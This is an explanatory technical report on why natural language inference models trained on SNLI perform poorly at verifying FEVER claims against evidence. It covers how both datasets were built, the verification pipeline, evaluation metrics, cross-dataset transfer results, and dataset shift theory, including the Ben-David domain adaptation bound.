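# Why natural language inference models trained on SNLI fail to verify claims against evidence, and how synthetic in-domain data helps

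## Natural language inference, claim verification and their datasets

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding what one short text, the premise, implies about another, the hypothesis. A system labels each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) gives the usual definitions of these labels. The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradicts it if the hypothesis must then be false, and is neutral towards it otherwise. "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport", but the reverse doesn't hold because the men might be playing cricket. Entailment here follows an ordinary reader's judgment rather than strict logic. For example, "A girl makes a snow angel" entails "A girl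 is playing in snow" only for someone who knows how people make snow angels.

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or gives too little information to say. The third label is usually called "not enough information" (NEI). The task resembles NLI, with the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, and supported, refuted and NEI seem to correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral. But models trained on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) do badly at verifying claims, even though they do well on SNLI's own test pairs. Further training on pairs assembled automatically from the target documents helps. Much of the explanation lies in how people made the two central datasets, SNLI and FEVER.

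### SNLI

Before 2015, researchers had little data for training neural networks on NLI. The hand-labelled collections from the main series of NLI competitions held fewer than a thousand examples each. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) set out to fix this in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, using about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw the caption of a photo but not the photo. Nearly all the captions came from Flickr30k, a collection of roughly 160,000 captions for 30,000 images.

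The worker then wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as one that might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one. The original caption became the premise, and each new caption became a hypothesis, labelled true, possible or false according to which kind the worker had been asked to write.

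This procedure balances the classes because workers write one hypothesis of each kind for every premise. It also led them to treat the premise and hypothesis as descriptions of the same scene, an assumption later called reference determinacy.

SNLI has 570,152 pairs, of which 10,000 are for development (tuning a model) and 10,000 for testing. Premises average 14.1 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and hypotheses 8.3. Workers kept their hypotheses about as short as they could while still making the label clear.

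Bowman and colleagues asked four more workers to label about a tenth of the pairs, including all those in the development and test sets. A label became the "gold" one if at least three of the five people chose it, and 2% of pairs had no such majority. All five agreed on 58.3%. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity, was 0.70 overall and lowest for neutral, at 0.60. For example, given the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella", three people chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction.

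Adding annotators can cast further doubt on the labels. The later ChaosNLI project collected 100 judgments for each of about 1,500 SNLI pairs, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) reports that the new majority label differed from the original for 25% of them. This figure doesn't estimate the error rate in SNLI as a whole, because it covers only a subset of the pairs.

In *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, Bowman (2016) tagged 100 SNLI test pairs by hand. Forty-seven required commonsense knowledge, and 28 depended on a relation between two words, such as "duck" and "bird". Because every sentence describes a scene, the pairs rarely involve the order of events, opinions or beliefs. A model can therefore master SNLI without having to work out whether something happened before 2005, which fact-checking routinely requires.

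### FEVER

FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) contains 185,445 claims to check against Wikipedia. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built it in two separate stages, first writing the claims and then labelling them.

In the first stage, an annotator received a random sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote single-fact claims about the page's subject. Because simple paraphrases would have been too easy to check, the annotator also received a "dictionary" of the opening sentences of the pages that the source sentence linked to. For example, an annotator who had a sentence on India's neighbours and the dictionary entry for China could write that India shares a land border with the world's most populous country.

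The annotators then mutated these claims by rephrasing them, negating them, making them more specific or more general, or replacing part of them with something similar or dissimilar. For instance, "Barack Obama toured the UK" could become "Barack Obama visited France". In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim without adding "not", so the team redesigned the interface to discourage this by flagging the word. The finished claims are close in length to SNLI's hypotheses, averaging 9.4 tokens against 8.3, but the evidence differs more from SNLI's premises.

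In the second stage, annotators labelled each claim without seeing the sentence it came from. They read the introductions of the subject's page and the pages it linked to, and could add any other Wikipedia page. They then marked the sentences that justified a verdict of supported or refuted, and these sentences are the gold evidence. For 16.82% of claims, the verdict requires combining several sentences. Annotators labelled a claim NEI if Wikipedia did not contain enough information to settle it.

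In their guidelines, Thorne and colleagues told annotators not to use their own knowledge and to err on the side of caution. For example, annotators were to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as NEI (not enough info) rather than refuted if the evidence was a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, because people can hold two citizenships.

Agreement among five FEVER annotators had a kappa of 0.68, about the same as for SNLI, although FEVER's annotators had to find the evidence as well as judge it. When their work was checked against that of experts with no time limit, 95.42% of the sentences they marked were good evidence, but they had found only 72.36% of the evidence the experts found. The training set is unbalanced, with 80,035 supported claims, 29,775 refuted and 35,639 NEI, whereas the development and test sets each have 3,333 claims per label.

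The most important gap in the data for what follows is that NEI claims come with no evidence. In the records that Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "fever"* displays, a supported claim about the actor Nikolaj Coster-Waldau has a page and a sentence number, while an NEI claim has an empty page field and −1 for the sentence number. The annotators had nothing to mark for NEI claims, but this leaves a classifier with a hypothesis and no premise. Anyone training on all three labels has to pair each NEI claim with a sentence in place of the missing evidence, and different ways of choosing that sentence give different models.

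The NotEnoughInfo (NEI) label does not prove that Wikipedia lacks evidence about a claim. After a public competition on FEVER, volunteers examined sentences that the competing systems had retrieved for 618 claims. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports that they found evidence for or against 87 claims labelled NEI. The volunteers were working on claims that systems had tended to get wrong, so the rate of such labelling errors is probably lower across the whole dataset.

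### One claim through a pipeline

A verification system must find evidence before it can judge it, and the baseline released with FEVER does both in a pipeline of three components. One FEVER claim, which annotators marked as supported, is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States.

1. **Document retrieval.** The system compares the claim with the pages in a collection of some 5.4 million and keeps the five most similar. Its measure, TF-IDF, gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a text and the rarer it is elsewhere. For this claim the five need to include the page on the 1992 Los Angeles riots and the one on Los Angeles County. The second is harder to find, because the claim never names the county.
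2. **Sentence selection.** The system ranks the sentences on those pages by the same kind of similarity and keeps five. Two of them are essential: one that places the riots in Los Angeles County, and one that calls it the most populous county in the country.
3. **Classification.** The system joins the selected sentences into a single text and passes it, with the claim, to an NLI model. Neither essential sentence settles the matter alone. If both have survived, the right answer is supported.

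Some evidence is lost at each step. Excluding NEI claims, the five retrieved pages contained a full set of evidence for 55.30% of development claims, and the five selected sentences did so for 44.22%. On the test set, annotators had marked only 10.79% of the selected sentences as evidence. Some of the others were good evidence that the annotators had missed, but most of the text that reaches the classifier shares words with the claim without supporting or refuting it. A large part of the classifier's job is therefore to recognise such text as uninformative.

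Most of the 23 teams in the 2018 competition kept the three stages. The winning team, UNC-NLP, treated verification as NLI, feeding all the selected evidence to its classifier as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. Research still follows the same broad design, which *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) describes as a sequence of claim identification, evidence retrieval and verdict generation. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains that AVeriTeC, a newer competition on real-world claims and web evidence, adds a fourth verdict for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence.

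### The decomposable attention model

For the third stage, Thorne and colleagues used a model from the SNLI leaderboard. Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) designed it in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, on the hunch that many inferences need only local matches between words. For example, if a thunderstorm means that Bob "cannot sleep", a reader can infer that "Bob is awake" by matching "cannot sleep" with "awake". The model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes how people use the word. In the first step, *attend*, a small neural network F transforms every word vector, and the product F(aᵢ)·F(bⱼ) scores how well premise word aᵢ matches hypothesis word bⱼ. The model converts the scores for aᵢ into weights that add up to one and uses them to average the hypothesis vectors. The average, βᵢ, represents the part of the hypothesis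 that aligns with aᵢ. The same calculation in the other direction gives each bⱼ its counterpart αⱼ in the premise. In the second step, *compare*, a network G takes each word together with its counterpart and produces a comparison vector. In the last step, *aggregate*, the model adds up the comparison vectors for each sentence, and a network H turns the two sums into a score for each label.

A sum is the same in any order, so the basic model has no information about word order. It still labelled 86.3% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, with about 382,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) beyond the word vectors. A variant that also relates the words within each sentence reached 86.8%, then the best published result. Such high scores from so simple a method reflect the nature of SNLI as well as the quality of the model. The model wrongly judged that "A woman closes her eyes as she plays her cello"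 entails "The woman has her eyes open", two sentences that largely match but contradict each other about her eyes. Larger models have since scored higher, and the results listed in the Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* reach 93.1% by 2021.

### Measuring success

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, but it can hide a lot. Suppose a classifier labels 100 claims as follows, with the correct label on the left and the prediction along the top.

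| | Predicted supported | Predicted refuted | Predicted NEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supported (50)** | 45 | 3 | 2 |
| **Refuted (20)** | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| **NEI (30)** | 6 | 18 | 6 |

The correct predictions lie on the diagonal and total 45 + 14 + 6 = 65, for an accuracy of 65%. For each class, precision is the share of predictions of that class that are right, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the classifier finds. For refuted, precision is 14/35, or 0.40, and recall is 14/20, or 0.70. For NEI, precision is 6/10, or 0.60, but recall is only 6/30, or 0.20. The classifier mistakes most uninformative evidence for a refutation, which can't be seen from accuracy alone.

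F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either of them is low. For this table, it is 0.86 for supported, 0.51 for refuted and 0.30 for NEI. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three, 0.56, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Some researchers use the same name for the harmonic mean of class-averaged precision and recall, which is 0.60 here. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, prove that the two scores can differ by almost 0.5 and recommend the average of F1 scores, which is what macro-F1 means in the rest of this report.

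Macro-F1 also has a weakness when used to compare datasets. Opitz (2024) points out in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that recall does not depend on how common each class is, but precision does, and therefore so does F1. If the 30 NEI claims in the table were cut to 10 and the classifier still labelled each class at the same rates, its precision on refuted claims would rise from 0.40 to 0.61 without any improvement in the classifier.

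FEVER also has a stricter measure, called the FEVER score. It credits a supported or refuted verdict only if the system also returns at least one complete set of gold evidence, while an NEI verdict needs no evidence. The original pipeline labelled 50.91% of test claims correctly, but its FEVER score was 31.87%. A program that answered NEI to every claim would have scored 33.33%. The winner of the 2018 competition reached a FEVER score of 64.21% on the competition's own test set.

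## The argument for transfer and the first results against it

The hope that a classifier trained on SNLI will also verify claims rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Judging whether evidence supports a claim is a case of judging entailment.
2. A model that is accurate on SNLI has learned to judge entailment.
3. What the model has learned holds for other text, including claims and the evidence for them.

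If all three premises are true, a model that does well on SNLI should be able to verify claims without training on any. It can't, so at least one premise must be false, though there are good reasons to believe each of them.

### The case for each premise

People who build verification systems often state Premise 1 explicitly. *A Multi-Level Attention Model for Evidence-Based Fact Checking* (2021) treats claim verification as a special case of NLI in which the system has to find the evidence itself. Thorne and colleagues also say the key difference between the tasks is where the evidence comes from. That difference disappears once a pipeline has selected its sentences. The standards of judgment are also similar. FEVER's annotators asked whether the selected sentences alone gave them "strong reason to believe the claim is true", which is roughly the standard an ordinary reader would use and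 the one behind SNLI's labels.

*GEAR* (2019), which describes a system for FEVER, calls it "intuitive" to transfer NLI models to verification and notes that several teams in the 2018 competition got promising results this way. These results are weaker evidence for transfer than they seem, because a team can borrow the design of an NLI model and train it from scratch on FEVER. Success then shows only that the same kind of network suits both tasks.

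Premise 2 depends on SNLI being hard to do well on by luck or memory. Each photo caption appears in only one of the training, development and test sets, so remembering captions doesn't help. Bowman and colleagues' simple classifier, which used only sentence length and word overlap, reached only 50.4% accuracy. The decomposable attention model of Parikh and colleagues reached 86.3%, not far below its 89.5% on the training pairs. Individual annotators matched the gold label 89.0% of the time, so the model was nearly as reliable as a single person. It also did well on all three labels, with development accuracies of 91.3% for entailment, 85.8% for contradiction and 83.6% for neutral.

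An experiment supports Premise 3. Bowman and colleagues trained an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sentence one word at a time, on SNLI and then continued training it on SICK, an NLI dataset with about 4,500 training pairs. It scored 80.8% on SICK's test pairs, compared with 71.3% for a network trained on SICK alone, so something it had learned from SNLI evidently helped on SICK.

But the same experiment gave the first sign that transfer might fail. Without the extra training on SICK, the SNLI-trained network scored 46.7%, which is lower than the 56.9% that Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) give in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* for always answering with SICK's most common label. The network also labelled more neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral.

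### The direct test on FEVER

Thorne and colleagues tested the whole argument in one experiment. They took a decomposable attention model from the AllenNLP software library, already trained on SNLI, and ran it on FEVER's development claims with the gold evidence, joining the sentences together where a claim needed several. Because the evidence was gold, retrieval errors could not affect the verdicts on supported and refuted claims. They compared the model with the same architecture trained on FEVER, and with a much simpler network whose only inputs were word frequencies and the TF-IDF similarity between claim and evidence.

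| Model | Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | SNLI | 38.54% |
| Decomposable attention | FEVER, NEI sentences from the most similar page | 80.82% |
| Decomposable attention | FEVER, NEI sentences chosen at random | 88.00% |
| Word-frequency network | FEVER, NEI sentences from the most similar page | 65.13% |
| Word-frequency network | FEVER, NEI sentences chosen at random | 73.81% |

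Random guessing gets about 33% on the balanced development set. The SNLI model scored only five points higher, at least 42 points below the same design trained on FEVER. The crude network also beat it easily. Thorne and colleagues did no further experiments with the SNLI model.

The result is clear, but a single accuracy figure doesn't show which errors the model made. Thorne and colleagues don't break the score down by label or say which sentences they gave the SNLI model in place of the missing evidence for NEI claims. If the model labelled every NEI claim correctly, those claims alone would account for 33.33 points of its accuracy, and the remaining 5.21 points would mean that it was right about only 8% of supported and refuted claims. If it labelled no NEI claims correctly, it was right about 58% of the others. The first case would be a failure to detect the connection between a claim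 and its evidence, while the second would be a tendency to detect a connection even when the evidence is missing.

The comparison also somewhat favours the models trained on FEVER, because the same annotators wrote their training claims and the test claims, and their NEI training pairs were probably made in the same way as those in the test.

The model's age may also contribute to the gap. Decomposable attention dates from 2016 and ignores word order. In the original design, words without a pretrained vector share a pool of 100 random ones, so two rare names can get the same vector. This matters little for SNLI's captions about dogs and beaches, but FEVER's claims are about named people, films and places. But the same design scored above 80% once it had trained on FEVER, so these weaknesses can't explain the gap by themselves. The test couldn't show whether a better model would transfer more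 from SNLI.

### The same test with newer models

At first, newer models did little better. In *WikiCheck* (2021), language models trained on SNLI never exceeded 30% accuracy on FEVER, while models trained on FEVER exceeded 80%. The 80% figure is for a two-class version of FEVER. If the SNLI models were also tested on that version, every "neutral" answer may have counted as an error, which would explain why they scored below random guessing.

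*Zero-shot Fact Verification by Claim Generation* (2021) gives results with and without "not enough info" (NEI) claims for a model trained on MultiNLI, a corpus that Williams, Nangia and Bowman collected by SNLI's method from ten genres of speech and writing. The model's macro-F1 on FEVER was 40.7 with all three labels, where random guessing scores about 33. Without the NEI claims it rose to 61.8, but guessing between two labels scores about 50, so the margin over chance grew only from about 7 points to about 12. Difficulty with uninformative evidence therefore can't fully explain the poor results, at least for this model.

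By 2025 most of the gap had closed, though SNLI was still worse than FEVER as training data for checking claims. Yang and colleagues tuned OLMo-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, on 128 examples per label from either SNLI or FEVER, each with a written explanation that the model learned to produce along with the label. On FEVER, the SNLI version had a macro-F1 of 61.9 and the FEVER version 69.2. NEI was the hardest label for both, with F1 scores of 38.7 and 48.1 respectively. On SNLI, the FEVER version did almost as well as the SNLI version, scoring 84.6 against 86.0. On six other fact-checking datasets, with the evidence supplied, the SNLI version averaged 55.2 and the FEVER version 64.2.

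Researchers still rely on the transfer argument. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) took an NLI model trained on MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI (NLI pairs that people wrote to fool models) and applied it to 2,035 scientific and clinical claims without further training. The model's macro-F1 was 0.316, compared with 0.794 for Qwen3 8B, a general-purpose language model.

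Much of this failure probably comes from the scoring rule, although the result resembles those from 2018. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues discarded the model's probability for "neutral" and compared only entailment with contradiction. The system could answer "not enough evidence" only when the two were almost equal, between 48% and 52% each, yet half of the claims had that label. They had tuned the rule on claims that were all either supported or contradicted, on which the same model scored 0.724.

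### Transfer between NLI benchmarks

The text, the task and the way of making pairs all changed together in the FEVER test, so its result can't show which premise is false. Training a model on one NLI dataset and testing it on another keeps the task the same, so Premise 1 isn't in question. A failure must then mean that Premise 2 or 3 is false, or that "entailment" is defined differently in the two datasets.

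Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, did this with six models. Two of them, BiLSTM-max and HBMP, turn each sentence into its own vector and then compare the vectors. ESIM and KIM also match words across the sentences, as decomposable attention does, and KIM adds word relations from the lexical database WordNet. The last two, ESIM + ELMo and BERT, build on language models pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text.

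SNLI and MultiNLI share a collection method and nearly the same instructions, but differ in genre. SNLI and SICK both consist largely of image descriptions, but SICK's pairs came from a partly automatic procedure. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis expected reasonable transfer between SNLI and MultiNLI and a larger drop in performance on SICK. They used SICK only for testing because it is small.

| Trained on | Tested on | Five other models | BERT |
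|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 86.1–88.6% | 90.4% |
| SNLI | MultiNLI | 55.7–64.2% | 75.5% |
| SNLI | SICK | 53.1–56.7% | 56.9% |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 73.1–80.2% | 84.0% |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 63.8–69.1% | 80.4% |
| MultiNLI | SICK | 47.9–54.1% | 55.0% |
| Both | SNLI | 86.1–88.8% | 90.6% |
| Both | SICK | 54.5–57.1% | 59.1% |

Accuracy fell every time a model was tested on a new corpus, by 24.9 points on average and by as much as 33.7. KIM's extra knowledge of words didn't help. BERT did much better than the rest between SNLI and MultiNLI, losing 14.9 points in one direction and 3.6 in the other. But it lost 33.5 points when trained on SNLI and tested on SICK, where it did about as badly as the others. No model trained on SNLI beat the 56.9% accuracy on SICK that comes from always choosing the most common label.

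These drops compare a model's score on the new corpus with its score on the old one, so they combine the loss from transfer with the difference in difficulty between the two tests. MultiNLI is harder than SNLI. When trained on SNLI, BiLSTM-max scored 86.1% on SNLI and 55.7% on MultiNLI, a drop of 30.4 points, but even when trained on MultiNLI it scored only 73.1% there. Training on SNLI instead of MultiNLI therefore lowered its MultiNLI score by 17.4 points, and BERT's by 8.5.

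This correction also undoes one of the study's conclusions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis take the smaller drops from MultiNLI to SNLI as a sign that training on many genres helps. But BERT scores 90.4% on SNLI when trained on SNLI and 10.0 points lower when trained on MultiNLI, a slightly larger drop than the 8.5 points in the other direction. Measured this way, the other five models also drop more from MultiNLI to SNLI than in the other direction.

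The failure on SICK is harder to dismiss, and the errors seem to have more than one cause. In one pair, a child is running over fallen leaves in the first sentence and a child is lying on a leaf-covered road in the second. SICK labels the pair neutral, but BERT answered "contradiction", as SNLI's annotators probably would have. The model had learned a different labelling convention. For another pair, "There is no one typing" and "Someone is typing on a keyboard", BERT answered "neutral", which is wrong under either convention.

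Transfer remains unreliable in more recent work. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tuned language models on 128 SNLI examples with two labels, so chance was 50%. OLMo2 32B scored 98.0% on SNLI and 84.1% on MultiNLI, but 65.4% on ANLI and 60.7% on SciTail, a dataset drawn from science questions. OPT 30B, an older model, did better on SciTail (76.8%) and worse on ANLI (53.0%). After controlling for accuracy on the training corpus, Boglioni and colleagues found that success on one unfamiliar test did not generally go with success on another. *MERGE* (2025) reports poor generalisation even on test items that differ from the old ones only by minimal replacements.

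### From failed transfer to its possible causes

These results make the FEVER result much less surprising. If a model can lose 30 points between two sets of image descriptions, its failure on Wikipedia doesn't prove that verification and entailment are different tasks. BERT's partial recovery on MultiNLI is also no reason to expect the same on FEVER, because BERT coped with new genres when the pairs came from a familiar procedure, and FEVER changes both the genre and the procedure.

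Models trained on one fact-checking dataset also have difficulty with others. In *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification* (2023), a BERT model trained on FEVER sentences had a macro-F1 of 54.75 on VitaminC (also based largely on Wikipedia), 39.72 on scientific claims and 25.95 on public health claims. Some of the loss from SNLI to FEVER is therefore likely to be what any change of dataset would cause.

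The possible causes undermine different premises. If claims and evidence contain words, topics and kinds of sentence that are missing from captions, Premise 3 is false because what the model learned doesn't extend to them. Premise 3 also fails if the problem is evidence several sentences long, because a model that has only seen single captions may not have learned to combine sentences, even though the relation is still entailment. If models do well on SNLI by relying on patterns in how its annotators tended to write each kind of hypothesis, they never learned entailment, and Premise 2 is false. If SNLI's labels assume that both texts describe the same scene, Premise 1 is false for entailment as SNLI defines it. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) take this possibility seriously in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, after finding that only 8.4% of an SNLI-trained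 model's "contradiction" verdicts were right on retrieved Wikipedia sentences, most of which had already misled another model.

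## Dataset shift and how it lowers accuracy

Models usually lose accuracy on data that differ from their training data, and researchers call any such difference dataset shift. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardise the names for its kinds in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. Let x be an input, here a premise and hypothesis (or evidence and claim), and let y be its correct label. Let P_tr and P_tst be probabilities in the training data and the new data. Dataset shift means that P_tr(x, y) ≠ P_tst(x, y). Since P(x, y) equals both P(y | x)P(x) and P(x | y)P(y), the difference can lie in the inputs, in the proportions of the labels, or in the relation between the two.

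### Three kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes between training and testing, but the right label for each input doesn't: P_tr(x) ≠ P_tst(x), while P_tr(y | x) = P_tst(y | x). For example, a careful reader would give a pair about the Los Angeles riots the same label in SNLI as in FEVER, but SNLI contains hardly any pairs like it. This shift lowers accuracy because real models don't learn the right label for every possible pair, and they make more errors on kinds of pairs that were rare in training.

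The inputs can also differ in the reasoning they require. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had GPT-4o-mini write out the reasoning for 24,000 examples from nine verification datasets. Most examples only required finding a fact stated in the evidence. Some datasets required almost nothing but matching words, while others required combining information in about half of their examples. A small verification model also made different errors on different types of claims. It relied too much on shared words when checking general claims and was too cautious with scientific ones. The proportions are approximate because they depend on GPT-4o-mini's account of what each example requires.

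In *Fact Checking Beyond Training Set*, Karisani and Ji (2024) come close to isolating covariate shift. They used two topics, politics and miscellany, with 7,900 claims each and only two labels, support and refute. They took a model already trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, trained it further on one topic, and tested it on both. Even with all the relevant documents supplied, the model still did worse on the unfamiliar topic, but only by a few points of macro-F1. This loss is much smaller than the gap of 42 points or more between the SNLI model and its FEVER-trained counterparts, so a change of topic alone need not hurt performance much.

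In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, the proportions of the labels differ between training and test data (P_tr(y) ≠ P_tst(y)), but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same (P_tr(x | y) = P_tst(x | y)). About a third of SNLI's pairs are neutral, but in a verification pipeline most retrieved sentences neither support nor refute the claim.

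In concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes between training and test, so P_tr(y | x) ≠ P_tst(y | x), while P(x) stays the same. In SNLI, a caption about two dogs in a field contradicts one about pets on a couch, because both are taken to describe the same photo. But when the sentence about the dogs is used as evidence, it neither supports nor refutes a claim that some pets are on a couch, so the correct label is NEI. Similarly, the claim that Shakira is Canadian should be labeled NEI under FEVER's guidelines, whereas an SNLI annotator would probably have chosen contradiction.

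Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered concept shift the hardest of these to handle. They also mentioned cases in which P(x) and P(y | x) change together, which they considered rare and, as of 2012, impossible to solve. The move from SNLI to claim verification is one of these cases, and it also changes the label proportions.

The move from SNLI to FEVER also falls outside the strict definitions because the two datasets belong to different types of problem. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve "covariate shift" for problems in which the input determines the label, and "prior probability shift" for those in which the label determines the input. FEVER's annotators chose a label to fit the text, whereas SNLI's workers wrote text to fit a label. The names are still useful for saying which quantity has changed.

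### What label shift does to precision

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% for every label and gives each of the two wrong labels to 5% of the sentences in a class. If the classes are equally common, its accuracy and its precision on "supported" are both 90%.

Now suppose a pipeline retrieves 100 sentences, of which 5 support the claim, 5 refute it and 90 do neither. On average, the classifier labels 4.5 of the supporting sentences, 0.25 of the refuting ones and 4.5 of the uninformative ones as "supported". Its accuracy is still 90%, but its precision on "supported" is 4.5/9.25, or about 49%, and its macro-F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.74.

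The general formula is

precision = π_S·r / (π_S·r + π_R·e_R + π_N·e_N),

where π_S, π_R and π_N are the proportions of supporting, refuting and uninformative sentences, r is the recall on supporting sentences, and e_R and e_N are the shares of refuting and uninformative sentences that the classifier wrongly labels "supported". When π_N is 0.9, even a small e_N does a lot of damage. To restore a precision of 90% in the example, e_N would have to fall from 5% to about 0.3%, which means a recall of over 99% on uninformative sentences.

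An SNLI-trained model may perform far worse than this. Chen and colleagues measured a recall of only 22% on neutral pairs, though they had selected pairs that had already misled another model. With that recall, the classifier in the example would label only 19.8 of the 90 uninformative sentences correctly and wrongly assign 35.1 to each of the other two labels. Its accuracy would fall to 28.8% and its precision on "supported" to 4.5/39.85, or about 11%.

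| Recall on uninformative sentences | Accuracy, equal classes | Precision on "supported", equal classes | Accuracy, 5/5/90 | Precision on "supported", 5/5/90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 49% |
| 22% | 67% | 67% | 28.8% | 11% |

On a test set with equal classes, the model with poor recall would still reach a passable 67% accuracy. A balanced test set like FEVER's can therefore hide most of the harm that a weakness on uninformative text would do in a working pipeline. The even split of errors is a simplification. If the classifier instead mistook all 70.2 sentences for refutations, its precision would be about 95% on "supported" but only 6% on "refuted".

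If only the label proportions had changed, one could correct the model's probabilities by multiplying each by the ratio of that label's new proportion to its old one, then rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose a model trained on equal classes gives a sentence probabilities of 0.6 for supported, 0.1 for refuted and 0.3 for NEI. For the 5/5/90 mixture, the ratios are 0.15, 0.15 and 2.7, and the corrected probabilities are about 0.10, 0.02 and 0.89, so the verdict changes from supported to NEI. But this correction assumes that the model's probabilities were right to begin with, and that the new uninformative sentences resemble the neutral pairs in training. SNLI's neutral hypotheses describe something that might be true of the photo, whereas a retrieved sentence may concern another person or event.

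*SciFact-Open* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) studied a real case of this kind. The original dataset, SciFact, contains about 1,400 scientific claims that experts wrote by rephrasing citation sentences from research articles. For each claim, systems have to search about 5,000 abstracts for those that support or refute it. *SciFact-Open* enlarged the collection to 500,000 abstracts and tested existing systems on 279 of the claims. The systems differed in how many irrelevant abstracts their developers had added to the training data for each relevant one.

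| System | Irrelevant abstracts added per relevant one | Precision, small → large collection | Recall, small → large collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerT5erini | 0 | 64.0 → 25.0 | 73.0 → 67.2 |
| MultiVerS, variant | 10 | 63.0 → 49.6 | 73.0 → 53.0 |
| MultiVerS | 20 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 71.2 → 40.7 |

VerT5erini behaved much like the classifier in the example, keeping most of its recall while its precision fell sharply. MultiVerS kept its precision but missed far more of the evidence. F1 fell from 68.2 to 36.4 for VerT5erini and from 72.5 to 52.4 for MultiVerS. The proportion of irrelevant text in training strongly affected which kind of error a system made, but no proportion prevented the drop in F1. This is partly because, in addition to the label shift, a collection a hundred times larger contains more abstracts that closely resemble a claim without bearing on it.

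The exact scores are uncertain because nobody could read 500,000 abstracts for every claim. Annotators checked 732 pairs of claims and abstracts that four of the systems had been most confident about. Wadden and colleagues counted all other new pairs as irrelevant. When they left out evidence that only the system being scored had found, F1 fell by roughly another 15% for most of these systems.

### A bound on the error after a shift

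Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on new data. It applies to tasks with two labels, such as "refuted" and "not refuted". Let S be the source domain, which supplies the training data, and T the target domain, where the classifier will work. For every classifier h in a family H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ.

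Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the classifier's error rates in the two domains. A high score on SNLI's test set means ε_S(h) is small.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the inputs in S and T differ in ways that classifiers in H can detect. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the inputs in S and some share of those in T. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two shares for any pair of classifiers. It doesn't depend on labels, so one can estimate such divergences from unlabelled text by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. The more accurately it does so, the greater the divergence.

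The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single classifier in H can achieve on the two domains together:

λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)].

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves this minimum. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement there. By the definition of d, this rate is at most ½d(S, T) higher than their rate of disagreement in the source domain. In the source domain, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these inequalities gives the bound. When d is estimated from samples, the bound has a further term that shrinks as the samples grow.

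Concept shift makes λ large. Suppose the pair about dogs and the couch occurs in both domains, labelled "refuted" in one and "not refuted" in the other. Any classifier will mislabel it in one of them. If pairs like this make up 30% of each domain, any classifier's two error rates add up to at least 30%. A classifier that made no errors on SNLI would then get at least 30% of the verification pairs wrong, and a larger model or more captions wouldn't help. Ben-David and colleagues write that when λ is large, "there is no classifier that performs well on both" domains. They expected labelling differences to be small in practice, as with a spam filter for a new user, since people mostly agree on what is spam.

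However, SNLI and FEVER share few if any pairs word for word, so a sufficiently flexible model could apply SNLI's conventions to captions and FEVER's to encyclopedia sentences. In that case λ would be small, but the divergence would be close to its maximum because captions are so easy to tell from Wikipedia text. The bound would then allow an error rate of up to 100%, which neither guarantees accuracy nor predicts failure. A small λ also means only that a good classifier for both domains exists, and training on SNLI alone doesn't teach a model FEVER's conventions.

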